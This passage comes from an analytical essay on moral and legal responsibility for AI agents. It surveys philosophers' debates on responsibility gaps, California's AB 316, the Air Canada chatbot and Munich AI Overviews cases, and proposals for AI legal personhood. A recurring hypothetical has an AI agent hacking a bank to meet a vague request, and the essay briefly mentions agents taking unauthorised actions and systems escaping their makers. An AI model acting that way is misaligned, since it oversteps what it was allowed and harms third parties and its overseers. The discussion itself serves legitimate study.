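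Some philosophers deny that Sparrow has found a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that his case rests on an incoherent presupposition, presumably that a machine could really make decisions without being responsible for them. That combination is at least possible, since small children make real decisions without being fully responsible. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead disputes the claim that nobody is suitable to punish. This is more promising if punishment can aim at something other than suffering, such as changing what the offender does next. Yet for a machine, that might just mean more training, which few grieving relatives would recognise as punishment.

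### What responsibility is for

In 2022 Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler argued that this dispute is largely about what "responsibility" should mean. Whether there is a gap depends on whether responsibility requires agency, control or something weaker, and philosophers who agree about how the machines work still disagree about that. Himmelreich and Köhler think the ordinary concept can't settle the question because it is vague and may not be the best one available, so they treat the gap as a problem for conceptual engineering.

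They map several ways of avoiding the gap:

- The machine itself is responsible, either because it is a moral agent or because responsibility doesn't require agency. Hellström, for example, replaces agency with a new concept, autonomous power.
- People have enough control over the machine after all, because responsibility requires less control than Matthias and Sparrow assume.
- Responsibility doesn't require control but some other relation to the machine, such as supervising it. Nyholm takes this route.

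To choose between these, Himmelreich and Köhler list six things people do with the concept of responsibility. The last column of this table applies their list to the basic bank-account case, assuming the company released the system without testing it properly.

| Use | What people do with it | Whom it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Judge people by what they have done | The company as reckless, the user as careless at most |
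| Answerability | Find who must explain what happened and stop it happening again | The company |
| Communication and education | Teach people what others expect of them | The company, and perhaps future users |
| Desert | Decide who deserves praise or punishment | Whoever skipped the tests, but for recklessness and not for robbery |
| Incentive | Give people a reason to behave differently | The company, which can change the system |
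| Compensation | Decide who pays | The company or an insurer |

These uses can apply to different people even when no machine is involved. If your neighbour's tree falls on your car in a storm, he may have to pay although he did nothing wrong. Parents may have to explain and apologise for what their small child did, without anyone thinking worse of them.

Himmelreich and Köhler then compare Nyholm's supervision with the stronger control that Matthias and Sparrow require. They find that supervision is better suited to deciding who has to answer and who needs an incentive, because supervisors already have the job of watching and correcting. Compensation doesn't require either kind of control. But they assume that the user trains the machine. The user in the bank-account case typed one request and couldn't retrain anything, so an incentive for the company would do more good.

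Desert is the hardest use to satisfy. Himmelreich and Köhler imagine a machine with a button that does nothing except create a small chance of killing someone. If you press it and someone dies, you deserve blame, although you had little control over the outcome. This seems right, but only because nobody has an innocent reason to press such a button, whereas people have many innocent reasons to ask an AI agent for help with money. Himmelreich and Köhler also suggest that we might redesign the concept of desert, but someone imprisoned for a crime he couldn't have foreseen will not think the punishment fairer because we changed the definition.

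They also prefer, other things being equal, a concept of responsibility that leaves no gaps. Their reasons are that people think somebody should answer for harm by machines that other people built and profit from, that officials in a democracy have to answer for their decisions, and that the public may refuse to accept useful technology if nobody answers for it. But a village that hangs someone after every fire, whether or not that person is guilty, leaves no responsibility gaps either. A better response is to treat the gap as several separate problems, as Santoni de Sio (2021) also does. If the company explains the break-in, repays the bank and fixes the system, it may not matter much that nobody deserves punishment for robbery.

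People might also fill a responsibility gap voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since an officer who signed would have agreed to be held responsible. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, object that the gap remains if nobody agrees to sign, and that declaring yourself responsible doesn't change what anybody else deserves. If a company's AI agents steal money from a bank, a director who signed for them can owe the bank an explanation and repayment, but signing doesn't make her guilty of theft.

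### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. In their terms, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. The AI system in the bank-account case could therefore be accountable for an evil without being responsible for it. They think this distinction would let us stop searching for a guilty human when there isn't one and concentrate on correcting the machine, for instance by reprogramming it.

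Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that morality is about evaluation, so it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent and then refuse to evaluate it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders can reply that we need some word for a thing that did harm and needs correcting. But that word doesn't have to be "moral agent". We already recall cars with faulty brakes without having to think of the brakes as accountable.

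Accountability usually involves giving an account, which brakes can't do but an AI agent might. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what software would need in order to take part in this. One review they cite found 113 conceptions of accountability in 217 articles, but Cranefield and Oren find some agreement about how it works. Somebody reports what they did, and a second party questions them and then reaches a judgment. The outcome may be to correct the error, penalise those responsible, compensate the victim or prevent a recurrence. Software that might have to give such reports would also need to decide what information to keep.

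The system that robbed the bank could do some of this. It could keep records, answer questions and perhaps send the money back. It couldn't pay for other losses, and only the company could prevent the next robbery. The original instance would probably be gone, so the bank would have to question a new one that had read the log. The new instance would know about the robbery only as a bystander does, unlike Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows what he is doing without observing it. Its report might still be accurate and useful, and the bank could benefit from it even if nobody deserved blame.

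Véliz thinks that only beings with feelings can be moral agents. She adapts the idea of a philosophical zombie, a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends without feeling pity or guilt. Véliz argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, that only a being with feelings can value anything, and that algorithms don't have feelings. To understand what is wrong with hurting someone, you need to know what pain is like. A robot that offers to carry your shopping doesn't know how aching arms feel, so your struggle with the bags is only an instruction to it, not a reason to help.

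The main objection to Véliz's argument is that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that algorithms may never behave enough like moral agents. Her example is a system that is told never to make people cry and so refuses to vaccinate children. This is less convincing than it was in 2021, because a language model can easily explain why vaccination is an exception. Véliz also wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, but a typed objection can now make an AI agent change its plan. She can still say that the typed objection is only an input, since the agent doesn't care about it. Her argument then depends entirely on the link between caring and feeling.

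Véliz supports that link with the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but feel no guilt or sympathy and, in her view, can't appreciate morality. They are good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, which is all she requires for sentience, so on her own account sentience isn't enough either. A moral agent would need something more specific, such as the capacity for guilt.

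Himma also connects moral agency with consciousness, but for a different reason. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Himma divides the second ability into understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. For example, a person who points a loaded gun at someone's head has to see that the rule against killing applies. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of this requires consciousness.

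Language models cast some doubt on this, because they can do the last three of these things in writing, and few people conclude that they are conscious. Himma's other point, that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame, is harder to answer. Negative feedback may improve a model's behaviour, but giving it isn't necessarily blame, just as a gardener who prunes a rose bush to change how it grows isn't blaming the bush. This doesn't exclude machines forever, since according to Behdadi and Munthe, Himma thinks a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious.

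Behdadi and Munthe think we should stop arguing about what moral agency requires, because many participants in the debate are talking about different concepts and we recognise moral agents by their behaviour anyway. They would rather we ask directly how far to include AI systems in practices such as explaining, blaming and apologising. Véliz replies that people ask whether machines are moral agents because so much depends on the answer. If they are, we should presumably sue and jail them, and if they aren't, somebody else has to take responsibility.

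But these practices don't have to go together. We might require an AI agent to explain its decisions without ever thinking of jailing it, and Behdadi and Munthe's approach makes such mixed answers easier to see. We still have to ask the old question of what a system is like, because that affects whether blaming it is fair, and so whether we should. They recognise a related difficulty, which is that if we held machines responsible merely because it was useful, we would need to explain why we shouldn't hold infants responsible for the same reason.

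### Whether a definition can create a duty

If everyone agreed tomorrow to call the system in the bank-account case an agent, it is hard to see how anyone's duties could change. The company would still have run the same tests, the user would have typed the same request, and the bank would have lost the same money. The company has a duty to test its product because the product can do harm and the company can prevent it, whether or not the system is called an agent.

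Halsband makes a similar point about brain death. Halsband thinks a new concept guides people only if it addresses the underlying moral considerations, and that conceptual engineers often overstate its effect by saying it settled what doctors and relatives were allowed to do. A doctor who wonders whether she may switch off a ventilator needs to know what she owes to a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. If she was unsure whether switching it off was wrong, calling the patient dead does not by itself give her a reason to stop worrying.

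Halsband links the concept to morality through reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting judgments about particular cases and general principles until they fit together. In the bank robbery case, we might start with the judgment that the user doesn't deserve prison and the principle that people should answer for what they set in motion. These conflict, so we might limit the principle to results that people could have foreseen. We would then have to check the new principle against other cases, such as a user who deliberately avoids asking how his AI agent makes money. He foresaw nothing, but only because he took care not to, so the principle needs another change. We would have to do this work before we could know whether calling the system an agent helped us state our conclusions.

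In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink give concepts a larger role. They argue that moral concepts mediate the effects of new technology, and that the moral implications of "brain death" developed as the concept and the medical technology interacted. This is compatible with Halsband's view, because a concept can change which considerations people notice and which cases they treat alike without being the source of the duties.

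Definitions can also change duties when a role already carries them. If a school requires the "responsible adult" on a trip to carry the medicines, then deciding that the bus driver counts as one gives the driver a new job. But this works because the school has the authority to make such rules and the driver has agreed to work under them. It would also be a bad decision if the driver couldn't leave the bus. An institution could likewise attach duties to the word "agent", but it would still need good reasons for giving them to one party rather than another.

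### Blame, prevention, repair and protection

The main concepts of agency differ less in their practical consequences than their supporters might expect. This table shows what each would imply for the system in the bank-account case.

| Concept of agency | Blame | Prevention | Repair | Protection of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action, on List's test | The system acted, but needs more than beliefs and goals to deserve blame | Change its goals or what it will do to reach them | People pay, since the system owns nothing | None from beliefs and goals alone |
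| Self-maintenance | Only the people involved can deserve it | Change what those people do, and avoid building systems that sustain themselves | People pay | None now, but perhaps some if it could do well or badly by its own standards |
| Degrees of agency | The profile shows what risks people should have expected | Lower its autonomy or efficacy | People pay | Depends on traits that most profiles leave out |
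| Agency as impact | Nothing follows from impact alone | Look for changes in all six channels | There is a list of people to question, but no rule for choosing between them | None from impact alone |

The answer about repair is the same in every row that has one, because a system without money can't compensate anyone, whether or not it acted. The recommendations for prevention vary more, but they are compatible, and a sensible company would follow several of them. It could limit what the system is allowed to do, train it to refuse illegal methods, and make the bank easier to defend without deciding what an agent is.

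The differences are greater for blame. If the system didn't act, we can blame only the human beings, and only for what they did or failed to do. If it did act, we have to ask whether it could also understand why robbing a bank is wrong and care about it. Véliz and Himma disagree on this point with those who look only at behaviour. Keshet would add that the system has to be able to commit itself to what it does. Even if the system deserved blame, the company could deserve just as much as before, just as we can fully blame both a man who robs a shop and the friend who persuaded him to do it.

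Whether an AI system deserves protection depends on whether things can go well or badly for the system itself, rather than on whether it can act or answer for its actions. Véliz thinks we don't need an algorithm's permission to change or delete it, because it doesn't care about its own existence. If that is true, its ability to plan a burglary makes no difference. List thinks a company can act, but nobody thinks dissolving one hurts the company itself, as opposed to the people who work there. Evidence that things can go well or badly for a system would count just as much for a chatbot that could only answer questions as for one that could move money.

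Sparrow is right that a machine we could really punish would also have claims on us, because both depend on its being able to suffer. The reverse doesn't follow, since a baby has claims on us but we can't punish it. So if we discovered that the bank robber could suffer, we would have a reason to treat it carefully, even if it deserved no blame. Without any sign that it could suffer, an investigator might still ask the company not to delete the model, but she would be preserving it as evidence, as she would a crashed car.

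## How the law treats AI systems that act

If the bank sues, a judge can order somebody to repay the money without deciding whether the AI system acted in the philosophers' sense. The law has separate rules for causing harm, acting for somebody else, holding rights and duties, and paying. Suppose a furniture shop's driver backs a van into your garden wall. The van knocks the wall down, but the driver is working for the shop, so the shop usually pays. Of the three, only the driver and the shop have legal rights and duties.

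The table gives the usual position, though details vary between countries.

| | Can cause harm | Can make contracts for somebody else | Has rights and duties of its own | Who usually pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | No | Generally not | The owner |
| Small child | Yes | No | Yes | A careless parent, if anyone |
| Employee | Yes | Yes, with authority | Yes | The employer, for harm done at work |
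| Company | Yes, through people | Yes | Yes | The company, as far as its money goes |
| AI agent | Yes | Lawyers disagree | No | The people or companies behind it, if anyone |

### The company and the child

A legal person is anything that can hold its own rights and duties. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes this status from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn baby is a legal person because she can inherit a house, but she can't sell it. At six she may want a pony and understand what one is, but if she signs a contract to buy one, the seller generally can't hold her to it. She acquires legal agency as she grows up.

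A company has no body, but it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. It does these things through people whose acts count as the company's. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of its staff into a decision of the company itself. Velasquez replied that only the members act, and that lawyers merely treat the company as if it had intentions. Courts can enforce a company's debts whether French or Velasquez is right. Fourie traces the idea of a corporate body as a fictional person back to the thirteenth century, long before the debate over whether firms are intentional agents.

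A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person without believing that it has a mind, or refuse to even if it has one. Fictional persons are useful when they make it easier to own things, make agreements and collect debts, so anyone proposing a new kind should show which of these it would make easier.

### What a Californian defendant may not say

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02, and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static web page. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025),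 its analysis of a bill to rule out such arguments. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since January 2026. If someone claims that AI harmed them and sues a defendant who developed, modified or used it, the defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

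This rules out only one defence. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, which in a negligence case includes showing that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. The defendant can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, what anyone could have foreseen, and the fault of "any other person or entity". Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill because they feared that judges would exclude these kinds of evidence, but the final text expressly allows all of them.

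The section defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. This definition is closer to the accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree than to the standard conception, since it mentions autonomy and objectives but not beliefs or intentions. It is also broad enough to cover a spam filter. Under the section, defendants cannot use the claim that such a system caused harm autonomously as an excuse, but the section does not rule out that a system can do so.

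The committee's analysis describes AI systems as tools and says that people are responsible for the harm their tools cause, however autonomous the tools are. The idea of an autonomous tool is odd, because we don't normally expect tools to make choices. But the committee wanted to settle who is responsible for the harm, and it could do that without a theory of what the tool was doing.

If you leave a ladder against your neighbour's house and a burglar climbs it, you can argue that the theft was the burglar's free choice and that your carelessness didn't cause it. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act. AB 316 bars a company from making this argument about its own AI system. The system can therefore act autonomously without being the kind of agent whose choice relieves others of responsibility.

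The words "or entity" could create a loophole if a legislature made AI systems legal persons. A company might then argue that its system was another entity at fault, which would bring back the forbidden defence. A judge would probably read the section as a whole and reject this argument, but anyone drafting a law on AI personhood in California would be wise to close the loophole first.

### The bank-account case in court

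Suppose the bank sues the user and the developer in California for negligence. Neither may argue in defense that the system caused the harm by itself. The user can still argue that he had no reason to expect the system to hack a bank, and show the judge that his request mentioned neither banks nor hacking. He can also use the log in which the system compared its options to show what he could have foreseen, but not to blame the system. His lawyer will have to word this carefully, because the log supports both arguments.

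The developer's legal position depends on what its tests showed. If it had seen the system suggest attacks on banks, as in one of Carro and Lagnado's versions, it can hardly claim that the break-in was unforeseeable. A developer with cleaner test results might still have difficulty making that claim. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that after several published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, anyone who deploys one ought to know that this can happen. This argument is convincing against a company whose business is running such systems, but less so against a man who typed one sentence into an app.

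Both defendants can also point to the bank's weak security, since Californian law makes an exception for harm that people bring on themselves through carelessness. If the developer had tested the system thoroughly and the user had no reason to worry, the bank might recover nothing from either. AB 316 therefore doesn't close the moral responsibility gap, and its supporters didn't claim it would. One of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill wouldn't make it easier for injured people to prove their case.

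According to Blycha and colleagues, California also sued OpenAI, on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. These allegations concern what the company did and said, so a court can decide them without settling whether any model acted.

### Google's own words

In May 2026, one of Munich's regional courts held Google responsible on different grounds, treating what its AI produced as the company's own statement (LG München I, 2026). Two publishers had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When somebody typed in the name of the publishing house, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then began with "Yes" and connected the publishers with disreputable firms. None of the linked pages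 made that connection, and the article cited first didn't mention the publishers.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect source of harm, so its operator is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation (Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). But the Munich court held Google directly liable because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources, and because only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The court also observed that the publishers would otherwise be poorly protected, since they couldn't sue the websites for a claim that no website had made.

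Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the summary gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Nobody at Google believed these claims about the publishers or meant to make them. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court noted that the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's belief. This counted against Google because it weakened the company's interest in free expression. On the standard conception, speakers make claims intentionally, but the court attributed these claims to Google even though nobody had intended to make them.

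The ruling has limits. The publishers asked for an order to stop the statements, not for damages, and under German law such an order doesn't require fault. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A few days after the judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges didn't regard AI summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand that the information comes from other websites. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have to settle the matter, since a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

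A break-in that a user set off is harder to treat as the company's own act than a statement in its search results. An earlier copyright case may be a better guide. LG München I (2025) held the operators of a language model liable for infringing text that it produced, because they controlled its production. Control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but not through a simple prompt. If judges extended this reasoning to break-ins, the developer would be liable in the basic bank-account case, where the prompt was simply "Generate money quickly", and the user might be liable in the version where he ordered the hacking. The ruling is under appeal, and copying song lyrics or prose is very different from emptying bank accounts.

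### Whether an AI agent is anybody's agent

The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat what engineers call AI agents as agents in the legal sense. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) writes that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and it has to honour a contract that its human agent signs. If using software freed the company from these obligations, the company would have a reason to replace its staff even where the software did the work worse.

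Adrian McCullagh, a lawyer at the University of Queensland, argues in a paper presented on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026) that "AI agent" describes what a system does but is not an accurate legal description. A legal agent must be able to consent to the role and owe duties of loyalty to the principal. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can do neither, and it can't hold property or bear responsibility.

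Suppose your AI shopping assistant orders 400 light bulbs. A court could hold you to the order because you set up the software to place orders in your name, and it wouldn't need to call the software your agent. The tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot didn't need to call the chatbot an agent either. But the label matters if the court decides that you aren't bound by the order. A human agent who exceeded her authority may have to compensate the seller herself. The assistant can't, so the seller has nobody else to pursue.

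Sometimes the legal agent is the company that sells an AI system, not the system itself. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court ruled in 2024 that a plaintiff could pursue a claim that Workday, a seller of AI screening software, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, which can consent and pay damages, and not its software.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, look for a way for courts to give weight to an AI system's behaviour without making the system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility), and governance (the practical arrangements for liability, regulation and insurance). Gervais and Nay argue that attribution doesn't depend on status: "The AI is the means of attribution,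 not its target." A judge could therefore examine how the system pursued the money to decide what the people behind it should answer for.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject personhood, but they think it is too simple to call AI systems "mere tools". They hold that liability must always attach to humans or existing legal persons, as Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reports. In their view, the type of liability should depend on how transparent, predictable and well supervised the system is. The options range from ordinary liability for fault, through strict liability, to a ban. The system in the bank-account case was unsupervised and did something its user hadn't expected, so it would be a natural candidate for strict liability, and the bank could then recover its money even from a careful developer.

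This seems the most useful of these positions, because it gives autonomy a specific role in deciding liability. The more a system can do unsupervised, the harder it is for a victim to prove that a particular person was careless, and the stronger the case for no longer requiring that proof. McCullagh reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that criminals have hacked. Developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for example through poor security, so victims may go uncompensated. He therefore supports considering strict liability or compulsory insurance.

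### A legal agent that is not a moral agent

Fourie is more open to giving AI systems a legal role of their own. Fourie's typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, giving eight combinations.

| Combination | Example | How Fourie classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult who can deserve blame | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
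| Legal, collective, non-human | A company | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation blamed for wartime atrocities | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | Joint authors who answer for a libel | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A company that deserves blame, not just a fine | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal powers | Controversial |
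| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. But because the typology separates legal agency from moral agency, legislators could give a system legal powers and duties without deciding whether it can deserve blame. Fourie considers this option because AI systems increasingly pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. In several security incidents in 2026, they took unauthorised actions that have not been traced to any responsible person or company. Legal agency would add a layer of accountability, and developers, owners and deployers would remain responsible.

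It is unclear what this extra layer would add. Fourie acknowledges that a penalty on the system might fall on the company, and replies that employees remain legal agents in their own right even while they work for somebody else. But an employee has wages to lose, unlike the system. And if the company pays the fine, the company could have been the defendant.

The typology also treats an AI system as an individual, so a court would have to know whether the legal powers belonged to the model's weights or to a single running instance. An instance would be hard to sue once it had stopped running.

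### Giving an AI system its own money

The best case for making AI systems legal persons starts from the problem that they have no money to pay damages. Suppose the law made the system in the bank-account case a legal person and required it to hold $10 million, or insurance for that amount, before it could do business. The bank could then sue the system and would only have to prove that it took the money, not that the user, the developer or the maker of some tool had been careless. Careful people would also be protected from ruin over something they couldn't have foreseen, and similar protection is one reason investors like companies.

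Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, examines how legal personhood for AI systems would affect people's incentives. The analysis, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats personhood as a way to separate a system's assets from its owner's and limit what the owner can lose. The first difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. For example, a firm with $5 million that directly owns 100 AI systems can pay in full if one of them causes a $3 million loss. If each system is instead a separate legal person with $50,000, the victim gets less than 2% of the loss. Requiring the firm to group its systems in fives would raise the payment only to $250,000, a twelfth of the loss.

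A large minimum for each system, such as the $10 million above, would help with that but wouldn't solve the problem of correlated failures. Many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make all 100 cause losses in the same week, whereas insurance works by pooling risks that rarely cause losses together. The model's developer is best able to prevent the defect, but in Zucca's analysis it bears only a small part of the cost under current rules. To give the developer enough reason to take care, the law would have to make it bear nearly all the losses that the systems' owners couldn't pay. By comparison, a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors can keep as little as 5% of the risk.

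Capital requirements can miss the worst failures too. Insurers commonly have to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect is likely to cause a disaster only once in 300 years, this rule gives a firm little reason to prevent it.

Zucca allows that personhood could work if the law added up liability across all the entities that one owner controls, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create. But once a developer is liable and has the money to pay, the bank can sue the developer, so the AI system doesn't need to be a legal person. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance without making the car a legal person.

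Agreements to transfer liability are another way to get victims paid. List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers design it to be moral or a transfer agreement fills any gap in responsibility. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous. He also argues that transfer agreements work only by applying independently justified rules for groups, so AI needs no special rules.

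Personhood would be more useful if there were no owner to insure. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard compare AI systems to the animals of medieval English law. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, which has a clear owner and does little damage. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is like a pit bull, whose owner needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied is like a fox, low in risk but hard to control. Wolves are dangerous systems that no identifiable person controls, such as a future network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents.

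If an AI system escaped its makers, legal personality could give a court a defendant to name, and the court might want to seize the system's earnings. But the system would have no reason to register, buy insurance or turn up in court. Its makers could be made to set aside money for it, and they are easiest to find before it escapes. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose a public registry that ties each AI system to one or more legal persons from the start.

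In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both human-style and company-style personhood for AI systems. They argue that rights like ours require consciousness, which today's neural networks are unlikely to have, and that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems increasingly work as swarms. That argument doesn't count against company-style personhood, since companies aren't conscious either. They object to "machine corporations" because of the risk of losing control, and recommend that human beings stay in charge. Losing control is also a serious worry with the $10 million fund, because a system that can own money to pay its victims can also spend money on other things.

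In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Its target is people who use AI to carry out criminal conduct (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). That description covers a user who orders an AI system to hack a bank, but it doesn't obviously cover one who only asked for quick money and whose system hacked a bank to get it. Theft normally requires an intention to steal, and denying that the system is a person doesn't establish that the user had one.

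## Whether the word "agent" should be extended to machines at all

Legislators can declare that an AI system isn't a legal person, but nobody has similar authority over the word "agent". Engineers have used it for software for decades and companies now sell products under that name, so a philosopher who objects can't have it withdrawn. She can still ask whether the rest of us should use the word this way.

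Extending a concept means changing it so that it covers things it didn't cover before. When Europeans first saw black swans in Australia, they had to give up the belief that all swans are white, but they didn't have to change what "swan" meant. If List is right that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, those systems are already agents in the ordinary sense, and the concept doesn't need extending. Extension matters to people who think these systems don't meet the standard conception of an agent, or who don't expect the debate about machine beliefs to end soon.

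### Keep, extend, split or replace

One option is to keep the ordinary concept of an agent and deny that it applies to machines. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, defended this view at a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Hattiangadi thinks today's language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The more immediate danger, in her view, is that people will treat them as agents anyway and trust them too much.

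In the 2026 article *Should we speak of machine agency?*, Eloïse Soulier of the University of Hamburg also opposes extending the word to machines. Soulier's wider research, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Eloise Soulier*, is about how our choice of concepts shapes the digital world and whether we can do anything about it. Soulier is also developing a relational account of autonomy, so not every opponent of extending the word thinks of qualities like autonomy as something inside an individual.

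People who want to extend the concept usually complain that it excludes too much. Latour wrote that if only human beings with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a cat could. His own definition includes all three, and Soltanzadeh's account of agency as impact broadens the concept in a similar but more cautious way.

We could also split the concept into several narrower ones. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic agency, the ability to act in the world given some information, from volitional agency, which means making decisions according to one's own desires. At the IVADO symposium, Jeff Sebo of New York University proposed three levels. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting to one's surroundings, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to examine and revise them. Sebo would ask which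 of these abilities matters to the problem at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

Finally, we could use a different word for machines. Van de Poel suggests in a footnote that leaving "agency" out of the name might be less confusing. Barandiaran and Almendros have made a start by saying that language models perform operations, but the corresponding noun, "operator", already means the person at the controls.

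### Stretching a word

People seldom choose between these options deliberately. They use a familiar word and find that it only partly fits. Fossa describes this problem in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*. Calling a self-driving car only a tool, like a hammer, leaves something out, but saying that it decides where to go implies more than you mean. Many writers use the awkward word anyway and put it in quotation marks.

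Fossa thinks we describe these systems in the vocabulary of living creatures for two reasons. Engineers design them to work unsupervised and adjust to changes around them, as organisms do, and organisms were the only model available. People have also told stories about lifelike machines since the *Iliad*, long before marketing departments began to exploit the habit.

The familiar words help people who know nothing about software grasp roughly what it is for. Engineers need them too, since it is hard to imagine building a recommendation system without thinking about how people recommend things. Fossa doubts that a purpose-built vocabulary could work as well, because it would be too technical for most people and would still have to be explained in ordinary words.

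Calling machines "agents" misleads people when they forget that they have stretched the word. Fossa distinguishes analogy, where two things are alike in some ways but not others, from what he calls homology, where we describe the copy and the original with exactly the same concepts. An AI agent is like a human assistant in that it keeps working on a problem when its first attempt fails. Someone who mistakes this analogy for a homology will also expect the AI agent to care whether its client goes bankrupt.

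Calling machines agents can also change how we think about people. "Computer" used to be a job title for someone who did calculations, and now hardly anyone uses it for a person. "Agent" is unlikely to change that much, but suppose a hospital lists nurses and scheduling programs together as agents and rates them all by the number of tasks they complete. A nurse who spends an hour with a frightened patient will score badly, because the hospital now judges her by a standard that suits software.

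Fossa recommends that we keep using the words but say where the likeness ends. He rejects the idea that usage settles the matter. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that people would one day "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", but in the same paper he called it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle whether machines can think. Fossa's advice works well for articles, which have room for qualifications, but it helps less with short interface text, such as a button that says "Ask your agent".

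Some words can be extended to machines without obvious harm. Audrey Durand, a computer scientist at Université Laval, pointed out at the symposium that researchers have long talked about "training" models without implying that machines learn as people do. Unlike "training", the word "agent" may well lead people to conclude that a company is not responsible for what its system does, which is the main worry of critics who study who benefits from the word.

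### Agency and accountability

Timaite and Castelle think that computer scientists have borrowed only half of the concept of agency. They follow the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. You have flexibility if you control what you do, can put your behaviour together to achieve something, and can anticipate how others will react. You have accountability if others can praise or blame you, if you have a right to do certain things, and if you have duties.

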